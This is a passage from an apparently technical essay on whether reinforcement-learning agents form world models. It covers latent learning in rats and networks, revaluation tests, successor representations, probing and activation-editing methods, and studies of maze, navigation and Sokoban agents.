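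The difference between a table and an explicit model matters more when the environment changes. Suppose the owner replaces the button with one that works three times in ten. A robot that calculates its bets from a stored probability has to change only that number. In the table, the entries for k from 3 to 6 are now wrong, and so are many entries for other goals that involve the button. A robot that relies on the table would have to correct each one separately.

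A table of first moves would also take up much more memory than the transition probabilities. With 50 attempts per transition, the table would need one bit for each of the observer's 960,000 either-or goals. Storing all 19,200 probabilities to the nearest fiftieth would take about 115,000 bits, at six bits each. The robot could shorten the table by storing, for each transition, only the value of k at which its choice changes. Dividing that value by the number of attempts gives the observer's estimate of the probability. Limited memory therefore favours storing something close to the transition probabilities, but these theorems don't show that training finds the shorter form, and a large network may have room for the longer one.

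## Where the views part, and which experiments can decide between them

The theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the agent. People disagree about which assumptions fit real agents and about what should count as having a model.

Whether an agent must represent the variables its reward ignores depends largely on which goals it must serve. None of the theorems requires a robot that only delivers parcels in a corridor that never changes to track the fountain. The dispute is over agents with broader tasks. For example, the instructions people give a household robot might depend on nearly everything in the house, or only on a small part that the robot can model separately.

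The answer also depends on which changes the agent must handle. If all that changes is how often the door starts shut, the robot can keep the same policy and needs no new causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt assume an agent that copes with every local intervention and every mixture of them. Real agents probably fall between these two cases.

Researchers disagree about what counts as representing something. Richens and colleagues require only that an observer can recover the transition probabilities from the policy. Li and colleagues look for a simple function that computes the state from the activations, while Thobani requires predictions that the agent itself can use. A table of bets about the button would meet Richens and colleagues' standard but not Thobani's. Experiments can show which standards a particular agent meets, but not which standard should define "world model".

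The remaining disagreement is about whether training discards the information that an agent could, in theory, do without. The robot can lose track of the fountain without losing reward, but information about the fountain from its camera might stay in its network anyway. A network can also store a fact without being able to use it on a new task.

### Latent learning in rats

*Latent learning* means acquiring information that the current task doesn't reward but that may help with a later one. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested whether hungry rats would learn the layout of a maze without a food reward. Each rat ran the maze once a day. One group found food in the goal box every day, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that from day 12, after a single meal in the maze, the third group did as well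 as the rats that had found food from the start. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots the groups' average times over 22 days.

Simple trial-and-error learning can't easily explain such a fast improvement. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) simulates a maze with 14 junctions, based on Tolman's. If a basic Q-learning agent in a maze like this updates its values once per move, the first rewarded run changes only the value of the last choice. The next run changes the value of the choice before that, so the food doesn't affect the first junction's values until the fourteenth rewarded run. Some model-free methods spread the reward back faster, but they still wouldn't explain why unrewarded practice helps.

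The rats may have had a reward other than food, since a trial in these experiments ends when the rat reaches the empty goal box, and leaving the maze may itself be rewarding. In a study by Karn and Munn, which Menezes and colleagues describe, some rats explored the maze for a fixed time, and the experimenters then removed them from wherever they were. These rats later learned to find food faster than rats that had not explored the maze, but more slowly than rats whose exploration had always ended at the future food location. Leaving the maze at the goal may therefore explain part of the benefit, but not all.

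The rats learned about the maze before its layout affected whether they got food, which is evidence against the idea that an animal learns only what its current reward requires. But finding food matters throughout a rat's life, so the result doesn't show that rats learn about things that never affect any of their goals.

Tolman's separate "sunburst maze" experiment, which seemed to show that rats can use a mental map to find shortcuts, has weaker support. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 46 replication experiments, found that only a few reproduced the main effect. It does not dispute the wider evidence that animals form mental maps.

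### Latent learning in neural networks

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test for artificial agents. Each maze contained 20 objects. During training, the agent had to find 15 of them on request. It was never asked to find the other five, although it often passed them. These five differed from maze to maze, so each object could be a target in some mazes. The agent saw only a 5 × 5 window around itself. One version used reinforcement learning from images, and another trained the agent to imitate optimal routes through a maze drawn in text characters.

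In both versions, the agents did much worse with the five objects than with familiar targets, even when they had to reach the familiar targets from new starting points. Some of their successes came simply from exploring until they found the object.

The agents' training included a penalty for failing to reconstruct or predict what they observed, so it did not simply let them ignore objects they never needed. This counts against the obvious explanation that they had discarded those objects' locations. The researchers' experiments with text show more clearly that a network can keep information and still fail to use it.

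In one experiment, a language model was trained on 4,096 codebooks, each assigning an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the written definition but never in a coding exercise. The model learned to recite the definitions and could use those pairs in an exercise when given the definition, but its accuracy was close to zero when it had to encode with them from memory.

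Lampinen and colleagues then gave the networks records of past experience to consult, including at least one relevant to the test. This largely solved the codebook problem. It also significantly improved performance with the neglected objects in the mazes, though the networks still succeeded far less often with these than with familiar targets. In a control experiment, irrelevant records gave no substantial benefit. The networks also needed practice in using information supplied in their input. Without it, accuracy on the codebook test was only about 6%, even with the records.

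These records came from an "oracle", meaning the experimenters made sure the relevant one was included. A real agent would have to find it among everything it had experienced. The results show that access to old experience can help, but not that an agent could find the right experience on its own.

Passing the test can also be misleading. In another dataset, similar things tended to share properties, and even the network without records answered many questions about facts missing from its training. It could guess that an eagle has wings, for example, because it associated eagles with birds. When the experimenters reduced these associations, performance fell.

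To run a latent learning test on the delivery robot, we could train it on deliveries and then reward it for reaching position 2 when the fountain is in phase 8. If it learned this faster than a robot that had never been in the corridor, it would have kept something useful from its deliveries, but perhaps only how to move. A fairer comparison would be with a robot that had practised deliveries beside a fountain whose phases came in random order. If the original robot learned no faster than that one, it might have discarded the fountain's cycle or stored it in a form it couldn't use.

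### Changing the rewards or the transitions after learning

A *revaluation test* changes only the reward, or only the transitions, after learning and checks whether behaviour adjusts without full retraining. The simplest version has six states and two paths:

1 → 3 → 5, with a reward of 10 at state 5

2 → 4 → 6, with a reward of 1 at state 6

The agent learns both paths and then prefers to start at state 1. The experimenter now makes one of two changes. A *reward revaluation* swaps the rewards, putting 1 at state 5 and 10 at state 6. A *transition revaluation* leaves the rewards in place but makes state 3 lead to state 6 and state 4 lead to state 5. After either change, the agent practises only from states 3 and 4, then chooses between states 1 and 2. The right choice is now state 2.

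An agent with a cached policy has stored "start at 1", perhaps with values of 10 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. Practice from states 3 and 4 updates the values of those states but doesn't change what the agent has stored for 1 and 2, so the agent makes the wrong choice after either change. An agent with a full model stores each transition and each reward separately. It can combine the old move from 1 to 3 with what it has just learned about state 3, so it makes the right choice in both cases.

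A *successor representation* lies between these two. It stores how often the agent expects to visit each state in the future, given where it is now and the policy π it follows. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines it as

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ I(sₜ = s′) ], starting from s₀ = s,

where I is 1 if the agent is in state s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is then the expected number of visits to each state, multiplied by the reward there:

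V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′), summed over the states s′.

With γ = 1, the row of M for state 1 has a 1 for states 1, 3 and 5 and a 0 for the others, so the value of state 1 is the reward at state 5. After the reward revaluation, the agent learns that this reward is 1, and the value of state 1 changes at once from 10 to 1.

In the transition revaluation, practice from state 3 updates that state's row to contain states 3 and 6. But the agent hasn't returned to state 1, so the row for state 1 still contains state 5. The value of state 1 therefore stays at 10, and the agent makes the wrong choice.

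| Change | Cached policy | Successor representation | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards swapped | V(1) = 10, V(2) = 1; chooses 1 | V(1) = 1, V(2) = 10; chooses 2 | V(1) = 1, V(2) = 10; chooses 2 |
| Transitions swapped | V(1) = 10, V(2) = 1; chooses 1 | V(1) = 10, V(2) = 1; chooses 1 | V(1) = 1, V(2) = 10; chooses 2 |

The successor representation passes the reward test without planning step by step, so only the transition test distinguishes it from a full model. Researchers have traditionally treated success on either test as a sign of model-based learning, though, as *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* notes.

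In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) ran behavioural studies of how people adjust to changed rewards and to changed transitions. Participants adjusted better to changed rewards. Neither a cached policy alone, which would fail both tests, nor a perfect planner, which would pass both, explains this difference. People may rely partly on stored predictions of where a choice will lead, perhaps together with some step-by-step planning.

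A successor representation also fails after some reward changes. Suppose the agent can go from state 4 to either state 6 or a new state 7, which at first has no reward. The agent learns to go to 6, so its row for state 2 contains no visits to 7. If the reward at state 7 then rises to 20, the best plan is to start at 2 and go to 7. But the stored row still gives state 2 a value of 1, because it was learned under the old policy. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes this as a drawback of storing answers in advance, since the agent can answer only certain questions accurately.

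Whether a successor representation is a world model depends on the definition. *Reward Bases* writes it as M = I + γT + γ²T² + …, where T contains the probabilities of moving between states under the current policy and I is the identity matrix. This sum equals the inverse of I − γT, so an observer can recover T exactly:

T = (I − M⁻¹) / γ.

But the agent itself never makes this calculation, and T covers only the moves its policy makes. The transition function must also include the effects of other actions.

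A successor representation can also produce latent learning. Menezes and colleagues gave a neural network version 50 trials without reward and then 50 with a reward at the goal. In the rewarded trials, it learned to reach the goal faster than an identical agent that had skipped the unrewarded ones. Like the rats, it benefited most when its exploration had ended at the place where the reward would later appear. This advantage may have come partly from having the agent replay the experience of staying at the goal, which was meant to imitate the time a rat spends confined there. The results suggest that Tolman and Honzik's rats needed some knowledge of where paths lead, but not necessarily a full model.

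Passing the transition test doesn't prove that an agent has an explicit model either. An agent with cached values could store individual moves and replay them after the change. Replaying the move from state 1 to state 3 would copy state 3's new value back to state 1. But the stored moves record how the environment works, so this agent isn't entirely without a model.

To test whether an agent represents an ignored variable, the change has to involve that variable. Swapping rewards between positions in the corridor wouldn't test whether the robot knows about the fountain. Suppose the robot already knows how to fetch water, and the owner reverses the order of the fountain's phases. The robot watches the new cycle from position 5, and the owner then asks for water again from position 1. If the robot arrives at position 2 at the right time without further practice, it has combined its old knowledge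 of the corridor with its new knowledge of the fountain.

### Probes and their controls

Behavioural tests can miss information that an agent has stored but can't use. A probe looks for it in the activations. For the robot, we would record the activations of one layer during many deliveries, along with the fountain's phase at each step. The network's weights stay fixed while we fit a linear probe, which calculates a score for each phase k from the list of activations h:

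score(k) = wₖ · h + bₖ.

The probe picks the phase with the highest score. We choose the weights wₖ and bₖ that make it most accurate on one part of the recordings, then measure its accuracy on the rest, where random guessing would be right one time in eight.

In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) used this method on networks trained on nine Atari games without access to the rewards. They fitted probes to predict whether a reward occurred, using 80,000 of 100,000 frames from a public dataset of another agent's play. Networks whose probes predicted reward more accurately also tended to support better play after reinforcement learning. Earlier studies had probed for things like the locations of objects but, according to Zhang and colleagues, had not shown that higher probe scores went with better play. The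 accuracy of a reward probe may therefore predict performance, but this doesn't tell us whether a network benefits from information about a variable that the reward ignores.

An accurate probe doesn't prove that training taught the network anything, because the camera image contains the fountain and a network with random weights may pass much of that information on. We therefore need to fit the same kind of probe to an untrained copy of the network. If the probe finds the right phase 90% of the time in the untrained network and 60% of the time in the trained one, training has made the phase harder to read. If the scores are reversed, training has made it easier to read, even though the reward ignores it.

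The probe might also have memorized the answers. The robot's environment has only 80 states. If a layer has 100 units and the activations for the 80 states are linearly independent, a linear probe can assign any labels to those states without error. A *control task* checks for this. We give each state an arbitrary number from 1 to 8 and fit a new probe to these numbers. If the new probe does almost as well as the phase probe, the phase probe's score is weak evidence about how the network organizes its information. We can also fit the phase probe at positions 1 to 3 and test it at position 4, where memorized answers would be useless.

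Correlated variables need a further control. Since the lamp always matches the door in training, a probe for the door could be detecting the lamp instead. To tell which one the activations follow, we would need images in which the two don't match, such as an open door with a burnt-out bulb.

Some facts can't be probed this way. The button's reliability is always 0.9, so a probe can't learn from the recordings to tell that value from any other. A probe for the door also tests how the network represents the state, whereas the button's reliability is part of the transition function. We could train many robots with buttons of different reliability and compare their networks, but matching activations between separately trained networks is harder than reading a variable within one.

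Even with all these controls, a successful probe shows only that a variable is decodable. The robot with a separate block of units for the fountain would pass them all, although it doesn't use that block to choose its actions.

### Changing the activations

To test whether the robot uses a representation, experimenters can change it while the network runs. Suppose a probe for the door calculates w · h + b, with positive values for "open" and negative values for "shut". The smallest change to the activations that raises this reading by an amount Δ is

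h′ = h + (Δ / ‖w‖²) w,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the reading is −2 and w has length 2, the experimenter can raise it to +2 by adding w once. The camera still shows a shut door. If the robot moves right instead of pressing the button, it is responding to the change in its activations.

The experimenter should make equally large changes in random directions, because any large disturbance might change what the robot does. She should also run the test at position 3, where a successful edit should change the robot's action. At position 1, the robot moves right whether the door is open or shut, so even a successful edit would have no visible effect.

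If the edit changes nothing at position 3, the robot may not use the representation of the door that the probe found. But it may instead have another copy elsewhere in the network, or the edit may have produced activations that never occur naturally and the later layers can't process. A negative result is therefore stronger if the experimenter shows that editing the same layer changes behaviour in other ways.

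A delivery robot should behave the same way in every phase of the fountain, so editing its representation of the phase should not change its actions. That result would show that the robot doesn't use the phase for deliveries, but not whether it could use it for something else. We would learn more by making the same edit after asking the robot for a cup of water, when the phase could affect what it should do.

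Richens and colleagues worry that experiments that intervene on an agent's representation of the world can become circular. To pass, the agent must change its behaviour appropriately after the intervention. They compare this to assuming that the agent performs well when the world itself changes. According to Richens and Everitt, an agent that performs well across enough changes must already have a causal model. Researchers who assume that an agent responds consistently to interventions in order to prove that it has a world model may therefore be assuming their conclusion.

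The objection is strongest when researchers assume this consistency instead of measuring it. The experiment can produce evidence against use, because the robot might not react to the edit at position 3. However, one success shows consistency only for that edit. A robot with the fixed rule "press if the door is shut, otherwise move right" would pass the test without being able to predict what pressing the button does. To test for such predictions, the experimenter would have to check whether the edit also changes choices that depend on the door's later effects.

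### Giving the agent many goals

The extraction method of Richens and colleagues uses either-or goals to test for the transition function directly. It doesn't need access to the agent's activations, so researchers could use it even if a company kept a network's weights private. But it can underestimate what the agent knows, because an agent might have an accurate model and plan badly with it. A probe could then find information that the agent's choices don't reveal.

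To test whether the estimates follow the true values, researchers could train robots in corridors with buttons of different reliabilities, such as 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If they do, the robots' choices must carry information about their buttons. A robot that always chooses the same option would give the same estimate in every corridor.

The same design could test whether training preserves information that no goal requires. Some robots would train beside a fountain that runs forwards and others beside one that runs backwards, while all learned to pursue many goals about the position and the door. They would then receive their first goals about the fountain. If a robot's estimates matched its own fountain, that would show it had kept information it never needed. A mismatch would be less conclusive, because the robot might know the order of the phases but not understand the new goals. Lampinen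 and colleagues reduced this problem by making each object a target in some mazes and not in others.

Most reinforcement learning agents pursue one reward and can't accept arbitrary goals. Richens and colleagues point to recent agents that can follow new instructions written in a formal language for sequences of events, and suggest extracting models from these agents to find errors in their behaviour.

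The table shows how each test would apply to the robot. Behavioural tests measure what can be recovered from its policy, sometimes after retraining. If the robot passes, the information is available to it when it chooses, but only changing its activations can identify the representation it uses.

| Test | Sense of "represents" | Door (upstream) | Lamp (correlated) | Fountain (irrelevant to deliveries) |
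|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent learning or reward revaluation | recoverable from choices after the reward changes | reward the robot for leaving the door open | reward a lit lamp, but only in states where lamp and door disagree | reward position 2 in phase 8 |
| Transition revaluation | recoverable from choices after the transitions change | replace the button, then test from position 1 | disconnect the lamp, then test whether the robot still relies on it | reverse the phases, then ask for water |
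| Probe with controls | decodable | compare with an untrained network | use images in which lamp and door disagree | compare with an untrained network; a lower score suggests that training discarded the phase |
| Change to the activations | used | edit "shut" to "open" at position 3 | edit the lamp and the door separately | expect no effect on deliveries; repeat after a request for water |
| Many either-or goals | recoverable from the policy | estimate the button's reliability | can't show whether the lamp or the door controls the other | informative only if the robot can understand goals about the phase |

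## What networks trained on reward keep and discard

Researchers have run some of these tests on trained networks, but have rarely run several on the same network. Most looked for information that helps the agent, such as where the walls are, so the evidence about what reward training keeps is better than the evidence about what it discards.

### Grouping states by value or by action

Halvagal and colleagues measured which states a network treats as alike. Their maze copies a labyrinth from a study of mice, and the networks saw it from above as a picture. After training, the researchers showed each network every state, recorded the activations in each layer and subtracted the average. For each pair of states, they then calculated the cosine similarity of the activations h₁ and h₂:

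h₁ · h₂ / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖).

The similarity is 1 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. If the average similarity within a set of pairs is well above the average over all pairs, the network groups states by the criterion that defines that set.

By this measure, the DQN network, which learns values, grouped states by homomorphism, while the PPO network, which adjusts the policy directly, grouped them by best action. Only 2.4% of all pairs of states were equivalent under the homomorphism, while 30% shared a best action. Because 62% of the equivalent pairs also shared a best action, the DQN network also showed some similarity between states with the same best action.

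DQN and PPO also differ in that DQN learns from stored past experience, whereas PPO learns only from what its current policy does. To test whether this explains why they group states differently, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with SARSA, which learns values like DQN but from current experience like PPO. They used a smaller maze and retrained the other two networks on it. The SARSA network grouped states as the DQN network did, so the difference seems to come from what the networks learn to predict, not how they collect data.

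It's less clear that the value-based networks had learned the structure of the maze. In this maze, the states that are equivalent under the homomorphism are also the ones that the value function treats alike, so a network that grouped states only by value would give the same result. In other environments, the two groupings can differ. In the robot's corridor, position 1 with the door open is worth 0.729 and position 2 with the door shut is worth 0.721. A network that grouped states by value would put these close together, although only one of them requires the robot to press a button on the way.

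A network's activations for two states could be nearly the same and still differ by a small amount that a probe can read, so high similarity doesn't mean that the network has lost the difference between the states.

Halvagal and colleagues also tested whether the grouping affects what a network can learn next. They trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced the output layers, and continued training on another game. The table compares these agents' final scores, averaged over three runs, with those of agents that had played only the second game.

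| First game, then second game | DQN: second game only | DQN: both games | PPO: second game only | PPO: both games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, then Breakout | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Space Invaders, then Breakout | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Breakout, then Pong | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Space Invaders, then Pong | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Breakout, then Space Invaders | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
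| Pong, then Space Invaders | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

Earlier training on another game raised DQN's score in five of the six cases and lowered PPO's in five. Halvagal and colleagues suggest that DQN had learned symmetries that the games share. Breakout and Space Invaders look much the same when mirrored left to right, and Pong does when mirrored top to bottom, which could explain why DQN did so badly when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong. But the direction of the symmetry changes from Breakout to Pong too, and DQN's score rose in that case. Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. Halvagal and colleagues call the link between grouping and transfer a correlation, and propose training PPO with an extra objective that makes it group states by homomorphism, to see whether its transfer improves.

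### Separate networks for acting and valuing

PPO also learns values. Its *actor* chooses actions, and its *critic* estimates the value of each state to guide the actor's training. In the maze network, the two shared their early layers. The actor's training signal evidently dominated those layers, and the critic's value estimates were less accurate than DQN's.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the actor and the critic separate networks and measured what information each one kept. They illustrate what to expect with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The episode ends early if the agent accepts a defective part. The actor only has to know whether the current part is defective. The critic has to know how many parts are left, because that determines how much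 reward the agent can still earn. Neither can do its job with only the information the other needs. An agent that knew only how many parts were left couldn't tell good parts from bad, so its best policy would be to reject everything.

The researchers then trained PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with procedurally generated levels. They estimated the mutual information between each network's features (the activations it passes to its output layers) and four other quantities. The table shows how these estimates changed when the actor and critic used separate networks instead of sharing one.

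| What the features carry information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two sets of features come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

The bottom row is the most relevant to world models. On the assembly line, the actor's ideal features have two settings, "accept" and "reject", and the current setting doesn't help predict the next part. The trained actors came close to this ideal, since their current features contained almost no information about what came next. The critics' features did contain such information, because the value of a state depends on the states that follow it.

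Garcin and colleagues prove that if the measures in the bottom two rows are both as high as the environment allows, the present features and action are enough to predict the next features under the agent's policy, without any earlier history. Separating the networks raised one measure and lowered the other in both the actor and the critic. The sum of the two measures did not correlate significantly with performance. Agents can therefore play these games well even though neither network's features form a self-contained model of how the game unfolds.

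The top row concerns a correlated variable. An agent that recognizes a training level can memorize what to do there, but this won't help it on new levels. Garcin and colleagues prove that the average return on the training levels exceeds the average return on all levels by at most

√(2D² I / N),

where N is the number of training levels, I is the information in the actor's features about which level it is in, and D is a constant at least twice the size of any value. Reducing I by 20% lowers this limit by about 11%. The actor can't always reduce I to zero, because the best actions may themselves be more common in some levels than in others.

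The 37% rise in the actor's information about value was surprising because nothing trained the separate actor to predict values. Garcin and colleagues traced the rise to the agent's experience. The critic influences which actions the actor learns to take, and those actions led to observations that contained more information about value than before. The actor extracted about the same fraction of that information as the shared network had. A probe may therefore find more information because the agent's observations changed, so anyone comparing two trained robots should probe both on the same recordings.

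### Maps in the memory of blind agents

A game-playing agent can usually see most of what it needs, but an agent that can't see has to rely on memory, which makes it easier to find out which information it keeps.

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach given coordinates in simulated copies of real houses. The agents received their position, their heading and the goal's position, but no images and no collision signal. They were rewarded for progress towards the goal and for reaching it. In houses they had never visited, they reached the goal 95.1% of the time, though their paths were far from the shortest.

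The network had a general-purpose memory with no built-in map. A linear probe on this memory detected whether the last move had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe using only ten of the 3,072 units reached 96%. The agent's current input doesn't contain this information, so the agent has to compare its new position with the previous one. Walls are upstream variables here because they determine which moves bring the agent closer to its goal.

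To test whether the memory held more than recent collisions, Wijmans and colleagues copied it into a second agent after the first had reached its goal. The second agent then made the same journey from the start. It had been trained to use such memories, but that training did not change the first agent. Each journey's score was the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, or zero if the agent failed. The first agents averaged 62.9% and the second agents 85.0%.

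Part of this improvement may have come from the extra training. Second agents that received an empty memory are a fairer comparison, and those with trained memories beat them by 13 percentage points. Memories from an untrained network that was led along the same path were no better than empty ones. The trained memories were equally useful for the journey back. The second agents also took shortcuts through places the first had never entered, so the memory held more than a record of the route.

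The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the area that both it and the real plan marked as open by the area that either marked as open. The score averaged 32.5% for trained memories and 12.5% for untrained ones. Some of the detail probably came from the drawing network, which had seen many other houses. For instance, when an agent had followed one wall, the network often added a parallel one, as in a corridor.

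The memory was incomplete, however. Blind agents often make excursions, in which they wander off, find no way through and come back. Of 216 journeys that the researchers labelled by hand, 62% had at least one excursion, and the average excursion took 101 steps. The researchers trained networks to work out from the memory where an agent had been, and these networks made systematic errors about the excursions. The second agents' paths also tended to omit the excursions.

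This result is compatible with the many-goals theorem. The agents trained on a huge number of goals, but they had only one goal in each house before their memory was reset, so nothing they learned about a dead end could help them later. An agent with several goals in the same house might have to return to the room where an excursion ended. To test this explanation, one could train agents to visit one, three or ten places before each reset and measure how well their memories preserve the excursions. If the theorem's reasoning carries over to trained networks, agents with more goals between resets should forget less.

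Wijmans and colleagues varied the number of houses instead. An agent trained in a single house, with fixed coordinates, learned almost perfect shortest paths there but never reached its goal in a new house. It could have succeeded in the first house by memorizing routes. The comparison covers only the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether its memory held a map.

The results for agents with a depth camera were mixed. By the same measure of overlap, floor plans from trained memories scored slightly lower (40.1%) than those from untrained ones (42.9%). By a measure that weights open and blocked areas equally, the floor plans from trained memories scored higher (61.8% compared with 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suggest that agents with vision may keep only a sparse map and rely on the camera for details. This fits Brooks's claim that the world can serve as its own model, at least for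 things the agent can look at again.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

A map of the house is still mostly a state representation. In *Probing for consciousness in machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025) decoded positions from the network of an agent that plays a video game, and these are also mostly a state representation. They count a probe that beats chance as evidence of a world model, but it shows only that the position can be decoded.

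In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for information about the future in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. One wrong push can make the puzzle impossible, so looking ahead helps. The agent learned without an explicit model. Its network has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board, and updates these numbers three times before each move.

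For each square, linear probes tried to predict two facts:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and if so from which direction;
- whether the agent will push a box off the square, and if so in which direction.

These two facts depend on what the agent does later, so nobody can read them directly off the board. Probes on the network's activations predicted both far better than probes on the board. A probe for a given square needs only the 32 activations that belong to that square, and adding those of the neighbouring squares hardly helps.

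Together, the predictions for all the squares usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, which Bush and colleagues interpret as the agent's plan. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded routes matched its later behaviour more and more closely during the wait. In some examples, the network appears to form an obvious route, then replace it with a longer one because the first is blocked.

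To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built puzzles that it could solve by a short route or a long one. Without edits, it took the short one. They then added a probe's weights to the activations, as described earlier, using the weights for "never" on squares along the short route and the weights for the direction that leads along the long route at its start. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they made edits of similar size with the weights of untrained probes. Each figure is an average over five probes and 200 puzzles.

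| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: untrained probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random control edits, made with untrained probes, changed the agent's own route in about three puzzles out of ten, though their success varied widely between probes. Trained probes did much better in every case, and their edits also changed the plan decoded from the network. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the representation.

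Bush and colleagues' experiment comes closer than the others to meeting Thobani's standard, which requires predictions that the agent itself can use. But one could object that a plan is not a model, since the instruction "push this box right" could drive behaviour without any prediction of where the box will end up. The connected routes and the repairs to blocked ones suggest that the network takes the effects of its moves into account. However, this evidence comes mainly from examples, and the experiment's edits directly test only whether the plan controls behaviour. Even if the network predicts those effects, the probes reveal only the future that the agent intends, which is a small part of the transition function.

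Every variable in this experiment also matters to the reward. A Sokoban board has walls, boxes and targets but nothing like the fountain. The study therefore supports the view that agents trained by trial and error can learn to predict what they need, but it does not show whether they keep anything else.

### Erased or only weakened

Studies of image recognition have looked more directly at irrelevant variables. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) describes a conflict in earlier research. According to one theory, deep networks compress away whatever their task doesn't need, but other researchers disputed how general this is. Networks that learn a new task often get worse at an old one, which shows that training alters or suppresses at least some features. But a network could also keep an irrelevant feature without using it.

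A network with two weights is enough to show how a feature can survive. Suppose one unit in the robot's network reads the fountain's phase with weight w and passes it on, with weight v, to the score for pressing the button. The phase then disturbs the robot's choices in proportion to vw. If the loss from this disturbance is ½(vw)², gradient descent in small steps changes the weights at the rates

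dv/dt = −vw² and dw/dt = −wv².

Therefore, v² and w² fall at the same rate, and their difference stays constant. If w starts at 1 and v at 0.5, the disturbance disappears as v approaches 0, while w approaches √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87. The robot ends up ignoring the phase, but the unit still carries 87% of the original signal. Without noise, a probe could read the phase as accurately as before.

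If v had started larger than w, the unit would have lost the phase instead. Many training methods also shrink every weight a little at each step, which would eventually remove the remaining signal. Whether a network erases an irrelevant variable can therefore depend on its starting weights and the details of training, even if the reward is the same.

A later study of images, *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024), found a result between the two extremes. Its network judges the direction of a target surrounded by distracting shapes. The researchers tested how well a classifier could use each layer to identify irrelevant features, such as the direction of the distracting shapes and the position of the display. These features became easier to identify in the early layers and harder in later ones, but even the deepest layers suppressed them only partly. The early layers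 didn't add information about the features, since a layer can't contain more about the image than the layer before it passes on.

Unlike the fountain, these features all affected the model's behaviour, so the researchers expected them to be only partly suppressed. The model also describes quick visual judgements, so it is indirect evidence about agents that learn from reward. But it illustrates why a probe on a single layer can be misleading, since a robot's network might encode the fountain's phase clearly in its second layer and barely at all in its last.

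Factors other than relevance also affect how strongly a network represents a feature. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which builds on Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, names several in its title. If the door were hard to detect and the fountain easy, a probe might decode the fountain more accurately even in a network that used only the door. The difference between the two scores would then be weak evidence of which variable the reward depended on. A better test would compare the scores for the same variable under rewards that do and don't depend on it.

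### Reward training after learning to predict

Many current systems have already been trained when they begin to learn from reward. A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it information about far more than any later reward will depend on. The question then is whether reward training removes that information.

Alignment researchers have argued about what training keeps and discards in networks that play the board game Othello. A network trained to play well seemed to have a worse internal record of the board than one trained to predict legal moves. One proposal was to train a network on legal moves first, freeze its weights, and add new layers that learn to play well. The frozen layers would keep their record of the board, but the new layers would not have to use it if simpler rules worked as well.

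Some people expect reward training to remove the record if the weights aren't frozen and training continues long enough. They imagine a version of Othello in which pressing a button on the first move wins the game. An optimal player would only have to know about the button, however complex the rest of the game is. They also cite chess endgame tables, which list the best move in every position with few enough pieces. A program can play these positions perfectly by looking up the moves, without any general concepts of chess, although computing the tables required the rules.

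Critics answer that this argument describes what an optimal player doesn't need, not what training does to a particular network. Many settings of the weights produce the same optimal play, and only some of them keep a record of the board. No known theorem guarantees that training on reward will remove this record from a real network, and developers usually stop training long before the weights could settle.

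The critics have the stronger argument about the general claim. In the two-weight example, training removes every trace of the phase from the robot's behaviour but leaves most of the signal in place, however long it continues. A network that has learned to predict and then receives a new output layer may often start this way, with a strong internal signal that is only weakly connected to the actions. But the example leaves out competition between features. If a feature that earns reward requires the same units, training may overwrite what they held before.

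Even those who expect training on reward to erase ignored variables in the limit think that a large language model controlling a robot would probably keep most of what it knew, because it has capacity to spare. They worry more about a small, fast model trained to copy the large one's actions, because the copy never has to learn anything those actions don't depend on. For example, a safety check that relied on the large model's knowledge of wet parcels might not work on the copy.

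Halvagal and colleagues described a small maze to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct in six formats and recorded its activations for each starting point. In every format, the model had similar activations for states that shared a best action. It also grouped states by homomorphism, but this was clear only when the description was a diagram that showed the maze as a tree. When the same connections appeared as a shuffled list, this grouping was no stronger than the states' depth in the tree would explain. A single failed probe can therefore result from the wording of the prompt rather than from information the model has lost.

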